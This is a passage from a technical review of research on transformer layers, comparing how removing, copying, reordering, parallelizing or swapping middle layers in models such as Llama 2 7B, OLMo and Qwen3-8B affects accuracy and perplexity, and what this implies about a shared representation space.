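Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest example. Cosine similarity ranks it among the least important layers, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average and lowered accuracy on the harder part of ARC to chance. Hinostroza and colleagues think later layers amplify a small change that layer 16 makes, as in the proof.

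How much a layer turns its input is only weakly correlated with the change in accuracy after the layer is removed. Across the 28 layers left after excluding the first two and last two, the correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The negative sign means that removing a layer that turns its input further tends to reduce accuracy more. Based on the squared correlations, similarity accounts for about 21% of the variation in accuracy change in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

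This test may make similarity look worse than it otherwise would, for two reasons. The correlations leave out the outer layers, which similarity does identify as important. They also pool the ten datasets, and a layer's importance varies a lot between datasets while its similarity barely changes. For example, OLMo loses about 41% of its accuracy on math problems when layer 14 is removed, but only about 1% on a set of coding tasks, and no single score per layer could predict both. This still doesn't support using similarity as a guide to function, because similarity misses such differences.

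Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by similarity and by the actual effect of removing them. The ranks disagreed in 93.8% of cases, close to the roughly 96.4% expected if the layers were put in random order. A count that ignores small differences is more informative, and by that count similarity was still substantially wrong in 53.6% of cases. The chart shows the small differences in a different colour but doesn't give the cutoff, which affects the comparison with chance. A random order would be substantially wrong in 83% of cases if differences of up to two ranks were ignored, but in only 54% if differences of up to seven were ignored.

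Choosing which layers to remove by measured accuracy instead of similarity does less harm on HellaSwag, where Gromov and colleagues had found that any removal hurt performance. Hinostroza and colleagues removed 22% of the layers in Llama 3 8B and kept HellaSwag accuracy above 75%, compared with 79% for the intact model. Some of the harm from similarity-based removal therefore comes from choosing the wrong layers.

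Similarity is still a fairly good quick rule of thumb for choosing which layers to remove. With a quarter of Llama 3 8B removed, and the same layers removed for all eight benchmarks, the average score was 60.1 when layers were chosen by similarity and 65.0 when they were chosen by accuracy, compared with 70.0 for the intact model. Several more elaborate measures did worse than similarity. Choosing by accuracy took 4.6 hours on average, versus about nine minutes for similarity, and its score fell to 50.2 when the choice relied only on ordinary web text.

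### Comparing subspaces instead of single states

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a measure that avoids the problem of a common component in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They showed Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, 24 examples and then had it produce the word for descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite". For each layer, they collected the last token's states over many concepts, subtracted the mean, and found the perpendicular directions that together account for 95% of the variation. These directions span the layer's principal subspace.

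To compare two layers, they measured the angles between the subspaces: first the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, then the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on. For $k$ such angles $\theta_i$, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i$$

Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1, and two subspaces have an overlap of 0 if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. Two planes that cross at a right angle in three-dimensional space have an overlap of 0.5, because they share one direction and their remaining directions are perpendicular.

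Overlap between layers was low up to about layers 36 to 40 and consistently high after that. In Sun and colleagues' matrices for Llama 2, by contrast, the uniform region begins after the first few layers. The models and tasks differ, but so do the measures. A component common to all tokens can make raw states similar from early layers on, but it doesn't affect the overlap.

The choice of token probably matters too. In this task, the last token is the same arrow for every concept. In early layers, little information about the description has had a chance to reach that token, so the variation there may be a poor guide to how those layers represent concepts at other positions. Xu and colleagues also found that the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variation rises sharply in the middle layers, which is consistent with information reaching the last token.

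High overlap from mid-depth on is better evidence for a shared space than high raw similarity, but overlap doesn't change if a layer rotates all its concepts *within* the subspace. Two layers could use the same two directions for "animal" and "tool" with the roles reversed, and their overlap would still be 1. Xu and colleagues did find that the relations between concepts stay nearly the same in the later layers, after fitting a separate linear translation for each layer. The translations change gradually with depth and are most alike in adjacent layers, which agrees with the drift that Belrose and colleagues found in smaller models.

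Small updates could also keep the overlap high. Csordás and colleagues found that, around the middle of the same Llama model, updates become much shorter relative to the residual stream and stay short until the last few layers. If later layers add little, most of the variation between tokens remains where earlier layers put it. But Xu and colleagues also altered states within a subspace shared by these layers and found that the model's answers depend on it, so the subspace is unlikely to be only a leftover that later layers don't use.

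### Similar states, different functions

If the states before and after a run of layers have high cosine similarity, skipping those layers barely changes the direction of the next layer's input. To support a shared space, the states should also remain similar after centring (subtracting the mean state), and be more similar for the same token than for different tokens. The information then keeps roughly the same direction across the layers. But skip connections carry earlier information forward whether or not later layers use it, so an intervention is needed to test whether later layers still read it from that direction.

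High cosine similarity between the states at two layers does not show that the layers perform the same function. It compares what has accumulated in the residual stream, most of which came from earlier layers. A layer's function is how it computes an update from a state. In the toy model, the states before and after layer B are similar, although neither A nor B can perform the other's function. Yun and colleagues note the same limitation in their own method.

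Comparing layers' updates gives a better indication of what the layers do. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers make opposing updates mainly in the first two thirds of the models, which includes many middle layers. When they changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. The two layers must therefore share some directions, since the second can detect what the first has written and counteract it. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B but had appeared in the middle layers by the time training was 21% complete, so the model learns it. This is good evidence both that neighbouring layers share part of a space and that they do different things there.

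## Copying, reversing, shuffling, parallelizing and looping the middle layers

Sun and colleagues tested whether the middle layers all do the same thing by replacing all but one with copies of that one. They also kept all the layers but ran them in reverse order, in random order, in parallel, or in parallel several times over.

These experiments, run on Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, alter the same middle layers that the skipping experiment leaves out. If a model has $T$ layers and $N$ is the last layer before the altered ones, the number of altered layers is $M = T - 2N - 1$. In Llama 2 7B, that is one layer for $N = 15$ and 15 layers for $N = 8$. In one place the paper gives a formula that produces a number two higher, but its examples match the one above.

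### Copies of the centre layer

In the first experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the weights of every layer in the stretch with those of the centre layer (layer 16 in Llama 2 7B and layer 12 in BERT). The centre layer then runs $M$ times in a row, each time on its previous output. If the middle layers all performed the same function, the replacement would not change the model's output.

Scores fell quickly in both models as more consecutive middle layers were replaced with copies of another layer, and Llama 2 7B soon scored no better than chance. This replacement did more damage than any other arrangement, and much more than skipping the same layers.

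The toy model shows how that can happen. Skipping layer B gives (1, 1, 0), and replacing it with a copy of A gives (1, 2, 0). Both results lack B's contribution to the third entry, but the copy also makes the second entry twice as large as it should be.

Sun and colleagues compared the states inside Llama 2 7B after skipping the central five layers and after replacing them with copies of one middle layer. After skipping, the pattern of similarity between layers matched the intact model's. With the copies, the states drifted apart, and their variance (how widely the entries of the vectors spread) rose sharply in the last two layers. In the painter analogy, one painter keeps drawing wheels on the same canvas until it no longer resembles anything the later painters have worked on. Sun and colleagues conclude that repeating a middle layer pushes the state out of the shared space.

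Some arithmetic makes the drift less surprising. Suppose a layer stack adds 15 updates, each a fifth as long as the starting state and perpendicular to it. If the updates are also perpendicular to each other, as those of different layers roughly are, their sum is 0.77 times as long as the starting state, and the final state has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the first. If all 15 point in the same direction, their sum is three times as long as the starting state, and the similarity is only 0.32. A real layer wouldn't add exactly the same vector 15 times, because its additions change its input. But even partial repetition would move the state much further in one direction than is normal for the later layers' inputs. This doesn't explain why the variance jumps only in the last two layers.

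Sun and colleagues infer from the result that the middle layers perform different functions, even though they share a space. The inference about different functions is sound, because the copies would have been harmless if the functions were identical. But the amount of damage is a poor measure of how much the functions differ, because a small error repeated $M$ times adds up.

*Folding Language Models into Themselves* (2026) presents a compression method based on the assumption that neighbouring layers are fairly alike. The method replaces each group of two or three adjacent layers with one block that runs two or three times, with a small correction to the shared weights at each step. Folding the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B into 18 blocks leaves 57% of the model's parameters. This is compatible with the failure of plain copies, which have no corrections and replace layers much further from the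 one copied.

Merging several layers into one by averaging their weights doesn't work either. Calvo González and colleagues did this with contiguous layers of Llama 2 7B, and the results were nearly identical to removing the layers. They suspect this is because the averaged matrices started training from different values. That would fit the argument about reordering entries. Addition forces all layers to use the same order for the entries of the residual stream, but each feed-forward part can still arrange its own internal entries in any order. Averaging two layers' weights therefore mixes unrelated internal entries, even if both layers read and write the stream in the same way.

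### Reversed and random order

In the next two experiments, every layer still runs exactly once. For reversed order, Sun and colleagues ran the layers in the stretch from last to first, then continued with the final layers as usual. For random order, they shuffled the layers in the stretch and averaged the results over ten shuffles.

Scores declined gradually in both cases and stayed higher than when the layers were skipped. The layers therefore still contribute when their input comes from a different layer than in training, which is stronger evidence for a shared space than the skipping results.

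Calvo González and colleagues found something similar when they measured perplexity in Llama 2 7B. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised it from 6.2 to 9.1, while shuffling the early layers or the last two raised it significantly. They think many middle layers work at the same level of abstraction, contrary to the idea that each layer builds on the features of the last. But perplexity still rose by almost half, so the order of these layers has some effect.

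Running the layers in random order did less damage than reversing them. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because reversal is the exact opposite of the trained order, so any shuffle preserves at least as much of that order. A random order keeps, on average, half of all pairs of layers in their original order.

How far each layer moves may also matter. In a stretch of 15 layers, reversal moves a layer by about 7.5 places on average, and a random order moves it by about 5. Immediate neighbours can't account for the difference between reversal and shuffling, because on average only about one layer in a shuffled stretch still gets its input from its usual predecessor.

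### Parallel running and the effect of averaging

Since the presence of the layers seemed to matter more than their order, Sun and colleagues tried running them in parallel. Every layer in the stretch received the same input, and the average of their outputs went to the final layers. Scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of math word problems, where they dropped more. Sun and colleagues call it curious that running the layers in parallel worked better than skipping them but worse than running them in reverse.

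The averaging probably explains it. If $h$ is the common input and $u_i(h)$ is the update that layer $i$ computes from it, the average output is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(h + u_i(h)\bigr) = h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}u_i(h)$$

Running 15 layers in parallel scales each layer's update to a fifteenth of its normal size. Reversing the layers gives them the wrong inputs but leaves their updates at full size.

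Sun and colleagues then fed the average back into the same parallel layers. In their painter analogy, a painter of wheels may add nothing until there is a car on the canvas, so a second turn could help. Three rounds were significantly better than one, except for a stretch of one layer, where one round is the intact model and three rounds repeat the centre layer. Looped parallel running did the least damage of all the arrangements in both Llama 2 7B and BERT. BERT sometimes scored higher than the intact model, including when only an added output layer had been trained for the task. Llama 2 7B stayed below its intact scores when Sun and colleagues repeated its layers two or three times.

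"Transformer Layers as Painters" also varied the number of rounds from 1 to 28. The best number grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, $M$, except when nearly the whole model (29 or 31 layers) ran in parallel. The paper doesn't explain this pattern, but it may come from the division by $M$. Each round adds every update at $1/M$ of its size, so about $M$ rounds restore the full size, provided that the updates don't change much between rounds. This explanation is inferred from the formula and doesn't require layers to wait their turn, as the painters do in the paper's analogy.

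In the toy model, $M$ is 2. One round gives (1, 0.5, 0). In the second round, A outputs (1, 1.5, 0) and B outputs (1, 0.5, 0.5), because the second entry is no longer 0 when B reads it. The average is (1, 1, 0.25). The second round therefore restores A's contribution to its full size and lets B start responding to A, as in the painter analogy. A third round gives (1, 1.5, 0.75) and a fourth (1, 2, 1.5), compared with (1, 1, 1) for the intact model. The second entry matches the intact model after two rounds and then overshoots, which is why there is a best number of rounds.

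The same reasoning can be extended to all the arrangements that keep the layers' own weights. For small changes in its input, the update of layer $j$ changes approximately linearly:

$$u_j(h + u_i) \approx u_j(h) + J_j u_i$$

Here the matrix $J_j$ describes how layer $j$'s update changes with its input. The first term is layer $j$'s direct contribution, which is the same whether or not layer $i$ has run. The second is its response to layer $i$. In the trained order, later layers respond to earlier ones, but not the reverse.

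| Arrangement | Direct contributions | Responses of later layers to earlier ones | Responses of earlier layers to later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained order | Full | Full | None |
| Parallel, $M$ rounds | Full | Almost half | Almost half |
| Random order | Full | Half on average | Half on average |
| Reversed order | Full | None | Full |
| Parallel, one round | $1/M$ | None | None |
| Skipped | None | None | None |

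For $M$ rounds in parallel, the exact share of each response is $(M-1)/2M$. This is 0.25 for two layers, which matches the toy model, and 0.47 for 15 layers. Each layer also responds a little to its own earlier output.

The altered arrangements in the table run from least to most harmful, in the same order that Sun and colleagues found. One detail fits less well. Their overall comparison used three rounds regardless of the number of layers, which restores only a third of each update when nine layers run in parallel. This still did less damage than a random order with full-size updates. Responses in the wrong direction may be harmful enough that smaller updates sometimes help, or the linear approximation may be too crude for long stretches of layers.

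### Running layers in parallel to save time

Layers that share an input can run at the same time on different processors. Sun and colleagues estimate that Llama 2 7B would take about half as long to run with its central 15 layers in parallel, given enough memory. Methods that other groups have built for this purpose add the updates instead of averaging them. With addition, one round in the toy model gives (1, 1, 0), which includes A's full contribution and nothing from B.

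Adding seems to remove the disadvantage that Sun and colleagues noticed. When Calvo González and colleagues ran layers 17 to 27 of Llama 2 7B in parallel and added their updates, perplexity rose to 9.3, about the same as after shuffling a stretch of similar length. This is what we would expect if averaging caused the disadvantage, but the two studies use different measures, so this isn't a controlled comparison of adding and averaging.

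The result also bears on the shared space because layer 27, which normally reads the output of layer 26, had to use a state from ten layers earlier. In *CQIL*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already tested single layers this way in the original LLaMA 7B. They gave one layer the input of an earlier layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. Most middle layers could use the previous layer's input with little effect on perplexity, but layers near the bottom and top were sensitive to the change.

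Running layers in parallel works better in small groups than in long stretches. Calvo González and colleagues ran layers 4 to 29 as 13 successive pairs, with the two layers in each pair running in parallel. This cut the number of sequential steps from 32 to 19 and raised perplexity only to 9.1. The loss in quality was about the same as when layers 17 to 27 all ran in parallel, though the pairs included more than twice as many layers. The second layer in a pair misses only the first layer's update, and the next pair receives both updates. Groups of three did less well than pairs.

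Calvo González and colleagues found a fairly sharp limit on how many pairs of layers can run in parallel before benchmark accuracy drops. With 14 layers of Llama 2 7B running as seven pairs, MMLU accuracy was 45.3%, compared with 45.8% for the intact model. An eighth pair lowered it to 40.8%, and a ninth to 35.2%. Fine-tuning can recover some of the lost accuracy. In Llama 3.2 3B with six pairs, training only the parallel layers raised MMLU accuracy from 46.9% to 53.0%, compared with 56.1% for the intact model. In the version of the study published in 2026, they report a 1.19-fold increase in throughput for Llama 2 7B, with a 1.5% loss in average accuracy.

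Zou and colleagues ran groups of two or four layers in parallel and fine-tuned the models lightly on 0.5 billion tokens. They also fed each layer's feed-forward part the attention output of the previous layer in its group, which is available because all the attention parts run first. This recovers a little of the lost order. With groups of four in the 7B model, it raised the average score from 60.9 to 61.2, and using the attention outputs of all earlier layers in the group raised the score to 61.5.

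Larger models lost about as much accuracy but saved more time. LLaMA-33B has 60 layers, and running 40 of them in groups of four, with the layers in each group computed in parallel, halves the number of sequential steps. Its average score over ten benchmarks fell from 71.7 to 69.3, with a larger drop on MMLU, from 58.2 to 52.0.

In *FFN Fusion*, Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) worked with much larger models. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 405B with many of its attention parts already removed, which left a run of 50 layers with only feed-forward parts. They fused 49 of these layers into four wide ones. The MMLU score fell from 84.2 to 82.8, then rose to 85.2 after further training.

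Fusing feed-forward parts is exactly the same as running them in parallel and adding their updates. Placing the expanded vectors of several parts side by side gives one wider part, and its compression step adds up their outputs. Sun and colleagues originally wondered whether one larger layer could replace several, and for layers without attention it can, with a small loss of accuracy.

| Method | Model | Layers in parallel | Accuracy, intact and parallel | Time saved per token |
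|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 18, in pairs | 65.0 → 63.2 (ten benchmarks) | 27% |
| Zou and colleagues | LLaMA-33B | 40, in fours | 71.7 → 69.3 (ten benchmarks) | 48% |
| Calvo González and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 14, in pairs | 45.8 → 45.3 (MMLU) | Up to 22% |
| Calvo González and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 10, in pairs | 56.1 → 54.8 (MMLU) | Up to 18% |
| Bercovich and colleagues | 253B model | 49, feed-forward only | 84.2 → 82.8 (MMLU) | 11% |

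The time savings aren't directly comparable, because Zou and colleagues saved time by using more processors, while the intact models of Calvo González and colleagues already split each layer's work between two processors. Fusion alone accounts for the 11% gain. Fusion and the removal of attention parts together make the 253B model 1.71 times as fast as the original.

Bercovich and colleagues also tried removing feed-forward layers instead of fusing them, in a 49B model derived from Llama 3.1 70B. Fusing 26 layers into three lowered the model's accuracy by 3.5%, whereas removing 15 lowered it by 5% and removing 20 lowered it by 8.7%. They then ran stretches of these layers in reverse order. The unaltered model had a combined score of 84.7, and the versions with a reversed stretch scored between 83.3 and 84.1. Fusing the same stretches gave scores within about 0.2 points of reversing them.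 The layers therefore contribute to the model's performance, but their order hardly affects these scores.

Bercovich and colleagues explain this by noting that the updates in the fused regions are small compared with the residual stream, so the direction of each part's input stays nearly the same in any order. The result is therefore less informative about a shared space, because it doesn't test the parts on unfamiliar inputs. The last feed-forward part in each run was an exception. Fusing it as well, in both runs, lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 8.25 to 7.30.

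Complete layers, including attention, are harder to run in parallel. To choose suitable groups, Bercovich and colleagues removed each layer in turn and measured how much the direction of every later layer's update changed. They then parallelized groups of four layers, starting with the least dependent. MMLU fell from 80.7 to 80.5 with one group, 80.0 with two, 77.9 with three and 56.1 with four. So the middle layers aren't uniformly independent, and success with a few groups is weak evidence that the rest can run in parallel.

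### Does reasoning depend on the order of layers?

Scores fell most steeply on ARC and GSM8K under most of the arrangements Sun and colleagues tried. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which they describe as semantic tasks, held up better. They conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on the order of the layers, perhaps because the model does some reasoning steps in sequence within a single pass.

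One of the paper's examples is a GSM8K problem about the total price of three sets of clothes, with shorts at \$16.50, pants at \$22.50 and shoes at \$42. The intact Llama 2 7B multiplies each price by three, gets \$49.50, \$67.50 and \$126, and adds them up to \$243. With the central three layers in parallel ($N = 14$), the model sets up the same calculations but miscalculates the results as \$50.50, \$70.50 and \$142. These amounts add up to \$263, but the model gives a total of \$192.50, which equals the sum of the first and third.

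The model evidently still selected the calculations the problem required but could no longer carry them out exactly. This suggests a simpler explanation, that any disturbance harms exact answers more than approximate ones. In a multiple-choice test, the right option only has to score higher than the others. The clothes problem needs four correct calculations in a row, so a model that gets each one right 90% of the time would solve only 66% of such problems.

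The skipping experiment supports this simpler explanation. Scores on GSM8K and ARC also fell fastest when Sun and colleagues skipped layers, which leaves the remaining layers in their trained order. A steep decline after reordering therefore doesn't by itself show that a task depends on order. The score would have to fall more after reordering than after an equally severe disturbance that preserves the order.

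*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026) examines what models lose when layers are removed and the rest stay in order. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, removing a single layer could cause a sharp drop on GSM8K or on coding problems, while summaries of news articles stayed about as good as before. The text often remained fluent even where math scores dropped. In the coding tasks, removing certain layers led to many more unbalanced parentheses. As in math, a small error of this kind can make the whole answer wrong.

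To rule out the effect of long answers, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still lowered accuracy substantially, so errors can arise within a single forward pass, without building up over many generated tokens. Removing several layers also lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 79.3% to 0.9%, and fine-tuning all its weights on GSM8K problems raised the score only to 51.5%.

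The scoring method can also affect results on the same questions. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MMLU in several ways. The model seemed much more robust when the test compared the probabilities of the given options than when the model had to generate its answer. With generated answers, removing middle or deeper layers lowered the score substantially.

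But tasks that require generating text aren't always more sensitive to removing layers. Gromov and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and its accuracy stayed fairly flat as they removed layers, much as it did without the written reasoning. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model only picks an option, fell as soon as they removed any layers. They count HellaSwag as a reasoning task and take this drop as initial evidence that deeper layers matter for reasoning, but Sun and colleagues use HellaSwag as their example of a task that doesn't need much reasoning. This disagreement makes it hard to test whether reasoning tasks and semantic tasks respond differently.

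ARC is a problem for the fragility explanation too, since it is also multiple-choice. Part of its steep decline may come from the normalized scores, which magnify losses on tests where the intact model isn't far above guessing. The results of Calvo González and colleagues for Llama 2 7B with nine parallel pairs make it possible to check this on tasks with the same format. The share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost can be calculated from their figures:

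| Benchmark | Intact | Nine parallel pairs | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier questions | 81.1% | 76.8% | 8% |
| HellaSwag | 78.2% | 73.7% | 9% |
| WinoGrande | 74.1% | 69.2% | 20% |
| ARC, harder questions | 52.0% | 44.9% | 26% |
| MMLU | 45.8% | 35.2% | 51% |

The easier ARC questions lose as little as HellaSwag, and WinoGrande loses nearly as much as the harder ARC questions. MMLU, largely a test of knowledge, loses the most. The intact model's score on a task predicts these losses better than whether the task involves reasoning. Normalization doesn't fully explain this, because MMLU and the harder ARC questions also lose the most percentage points. Questions the model only barely gets right are probably the first it gets wrong after any disturbance.

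Fragility therefore explains more of the evidence than a special need for order. Both explanations could be true, since even (7 + 5) − 6 may require one layer to use a sum computed by an earlier one, and either skipping or reordering those layers would break the calculation. A fairer test would skip layers in one version of the model and reorder them in another, adjust the changes until both versions had the same perplexity on ordinary text, and then compare their GSM8K scores. If the reordered version did clearly worse, the order would be the likely cause.

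## Swapping two layers compared with replacing one by the other

Replacing all the middle layers of Llama 2 7B with copies of a single layer ruined the model, while running the middle layers in random order did much less damage. A short calculation with two layers shows why, and why layers that can be swapped need not be similar.

### What each change does to the sum

Suppose layer A runs just before layer B, and the residual stream enters as $h$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the updates that the two layers would each compute from $h$, with $J_a$ and $J_b$ as the matrices for their responses to a changed input, as in the earlier comparison of arrangements. Layer B actually reads $h + a$, so the result is approximately

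$$h + a + b + J_b a$$

After a swap, B reads $h$ and A reads $h + b$, which gives

$$h + a + b + J_a b$$

After a swap, both layers' updates are still in the sum. The result changes by approximately $J_a b - J_b a$, the difference between the two layers' responses to each other's updates. This formula is approximate because it represents the responses with matrices, but it is exactly true that a swap changes only the responses, however large they are.

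If a copy of B replaces A, then B runs twice and the result is about $h + 2b + J_b b$. This differs from the original result by about $(b - a) + J_b(b - a)$. The first term, $b - a$, is the full difference between what the two layers write, and it does not depend on how a layer responds to changes in its input.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular and each a fifth as long as the stream, so the two layers write entirely different things. Replacing one layer with the other moves the state by 0.28 of the stream's length, before counting any responses. If each layer's response to the other is a tenth as long as its own update, swapping them moves the state by at most 0.04 of the stream's length. Two very different layers can therefore be swapped with little harm.

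Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, prove that reversing the order of the attention and feed-forward parts of one layer has an effect that shrinks with the square of the size of their updates. The same algebra applies to swapping two layers. Halving both layers' updates would quarter the effect of a swap but only halve the effect of replacing one layer by the other.

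Two layers can depend on each other even if swapping them does no harm. Running A and B in parallel and adding their updates removes $J_b a$, while a swap replaces it with $J_a b$. If the two terms are equal, as they are when the layers are identical, the swap has no effect, however strongly the layers depend on each other.

Real responses are much larger than a tenth. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, computed a layer's update with and without the previous layer's update in its input. In seven trained models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, the difference between the two results was typically 52% to 80% as long as the layer's actual update. These are averages over all neighbouring pairs, including the outer layers.

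If the responses were half as long as the updates and perpendicular to each other, the swap in the example would move the state by 0.14, half as far as the replacement. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so the swap's would be about a quarter of the replacement's. A swap should usually be the milder change, but it can still do harm.

### Two distances between layers

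Gabriel Garcia, an independent researcher, turns each change into a distance in *No Free Swap*. Let $p$ be the intact model's probabilities for the next token, $p_{i \leftarrow j}$ the probabilities with a copy of layer $j$ in place of layer $i$, and $p_{i \leftrightarrow j}$ those with the two layers swapped. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over a set of prompts, the distances are

$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j) = \max\bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftarrow j}),\; \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{j \leftarrow i})\bigr)$$

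$$d_{\text{swap}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftrightarrow j})$$

Either layer in a pair can replace the other, and the formula uses the worse direction. Garcia calls this conservative, but it makes the gap between the swap and replacement distances look wider. Over 32 pairs of neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, the average replacement distance is 1.13 in the worse direction, 0.37 in the better one and 0.75 if the two are averaged. The pairs rank in nearly the same order, from closest to furthest, under the worse direction and the average.

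Garcia measured the replacement distance for all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, using 100 prompts. The distance was below 0.10 in 98 pairs. If there are only two possible tokens and the probability of one falls from 90% to 72%, the KL divergence is about 0.10. The closest pair, layers 4 and 5, has a distance of 0.036, equivalent to a fall from 90% to 80%. Nine of the ten closest pairs lie within layers 4 to 8, and a looser group extends from layer 3 to layer 12.

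Layers 0 and 1 are 2.60 apart and are the only neighbours with a distance above 0.10. The text also gives a distance above 2.0 for every pair that includes the last layer, which can't be right if layers 22 and 23 are less than 0.10 apart. The swap distances for neighbouring layers in GPT-2 are about the same as the replacement distances, so the choice of test makes little difference there.

In Qwen3-8B, swapping two layers gives very different distances from replacing one by the other. Garcia measured the 102 pairs of layers that are at most three places apart. The lowest replacement distance was 0.171, between layers 15 and 17, while 18 pairs had swap distances below 0.10, all of them adjacent layers between 15 and 30. Layers 25 and 26 have a swap distance of 0.056 and a replacement distance of 0.334, about six times as high.

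In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than replacing one with the other in all 31 pairs. The swap distance was on average 0.30 times the replacement distance. But most of the replacement distances were also tiny, with 27 of the 31 below 0.05.

The calculation alone doesn't guarantee that swaps are milder. Garcia estimated the largest possible ratio of the change in each layer's update to the change in its input. This ratio averaged between 1.1 and 1.5 in layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 Medium and was around 10 in the last few layers of Pythia 410M. When the ratio is above 1, a layer's response could be longer than the update that caused it. But a layer reaches this maximum only if the update points in the direction to which the layer is most sensitive. According to *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), the strongest directions of adjacent layers line up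 little better than chance, except around the middle of OLMo, where the alignment was 3.8 times the random level.

### Choosing layers to remove by either distance

Garcia then used the two distances to decide which layers to remove. Each layer's score is its smallest distance to any other layer, and Garcia removed the layers with the lowest scores first. The table shows how much perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from its starting value of 12.1 for Qwen3-8B and 8.3 for Llama.

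| Layers removed | Qwen3-8B, by swap | Qwen3-8B, by replacement | Llama 3.1 8B, by swap | Llama 3.1 8B, by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5% | +11.2% | +9.2% | +9.2% |
| 3 | +10.2% | +48.1% | +40.3% | +39.1% |
| 5 | +45.4% | +116.5% | +85.0% | +84.7% |

In Qwen3-8B, choosing layers by swap distance did 2.6 to 4.7 times less damage than choosing them by replacement distance. In Llama the two methods tied, even though swap distance picked layers 24 to 26 and replacement distance picked layers 9 to 11. Garcia concludes that swap distance is the better guide when replacement distances are high, and that either works when both are low.

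The Qwen result is less solid than it looks because the swap figures for three and five layers come from a version that removed layers only from a favourable region, layers 15 to 21. Without this restriction, perplexity rose by 15.3% for three layers and 55.1% for five, which is still two to three times better than replacement.

A bigger problem is that the choices don't match the published distances. By the scoring rule, replacement should have started with layer 15 or 17 and swapping with layer 25 or 26, but Garcia removed layer 32 for replacement and layer 17 for swapping. The paper mentions an earlier measurement with fewer prompts, and the choices may come from that. Layer 32 also lies above the boundary at layer 25 that Westerhoff and colleagues found in the same model, so the contrast between replacement and swapping may partly reflect a difference between late and middle layers.

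In another of Garcia's tests, however, replacement distance predicted the damage from removing a layer better than swap distance did. Across pairs of layers, the rank correlations were 0.78 for replacement distance and 0.62 for swap distance in Qwen3-8B, and 0.64 and 0.48 in Pythia 1.4B. Yet when Garcia removed one to three layers from Pythia 1.4B, choosing them by swap distance again did less damage than choosing them by replacement distance. The damage was 9.8% against 18.0% for one layer, and 63.0% against 110.5% for three.

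There is no strong theoretical reason to expect swap distance to find removable layers. Removing layer A loses its whole update $a$, which can be long even when the swap distance is low. Garcia argues that if order doesn't matter, the layers' responses to each other must be small, so their updates add up and the weaker one can be removed. But the two responses can also be large and cancel, as Mudarisov and colleagues' result implies. Garcia does describe the link between swap distance and safe removal as empirical.

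### A comparison with CKA

Researchers often compare layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). At each layer, they subtract the mean state over a set of inputs and tabulate the dot product of every pair of states. CKA is the cosine similarity between two layers' tables, each treated as one long vector. It is 1 if the inputs have the same pattern of similarities in both layers, even if one layer's states are rotated relative to the other's. So a high CKA can't show that directions keep their meaning from layer to layer, as a shared representation space requires.

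Using CKA to choose which layer to remove also worked poorly in Qwen3-8B. Removing layer 7, the layer selected using CKA, raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for layer 17. With three layers removed, the corresponding increases were 24.3% and 10.2%. Garcia takes this as evidence that layers with similar representations need not have similar functions.

The one-layer result is weak evidence for that. Removing layer 10, which was chosen at random, raised perplexity by only 6.6%, less than removing the layer chosen by either CKA or replacement distance. Block Influence, Men and colleagues' measure comparing a layer's input and output, selected layer 17, as swap distance did.

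Kim and Lim tested CKA more widely by removing blocks of two to four layers. In the Pythia models and OLMo 1B, blocks with high CKA were generally safer to remove. In Amber 7B, CKA didn't help identify which blocks were safer to remove. Removing the two-layer block with the highest CKA raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the one with the lowest CKA raised it only to 26.9.

Pairs of layers with higher CKA also tend to have smaller responses, with rank correlations between −0.19 and −0.66 in the seven models. High CKA is therefore some evidence that one layer hardly depends on the other, which is different from both layers computing the same thing.

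### Distance between the layers, and training

Swaps are milder than replacements mainly when the layers are neighbours. Swapping two layers that are $g$ places apart reverses the order of $2g - 1$ pairs, because each layer also moves past every layer in between. Swapping neighbours therefore reverses one pair, while swapping layers three places apart reverses five. Replacing one layer by the other changes only one position in the stack, however far apart they are.

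The table gives the swap distance divided by the replacement distance. The first two models have 152 million parameters, and Garcia trained them to differ only in how they represent token positions. The figures are medians for these two models and averages for Qwen3-8B.

| Places apart | Pairs reversed | Small model, rotary positions | Small model, absolute positions | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
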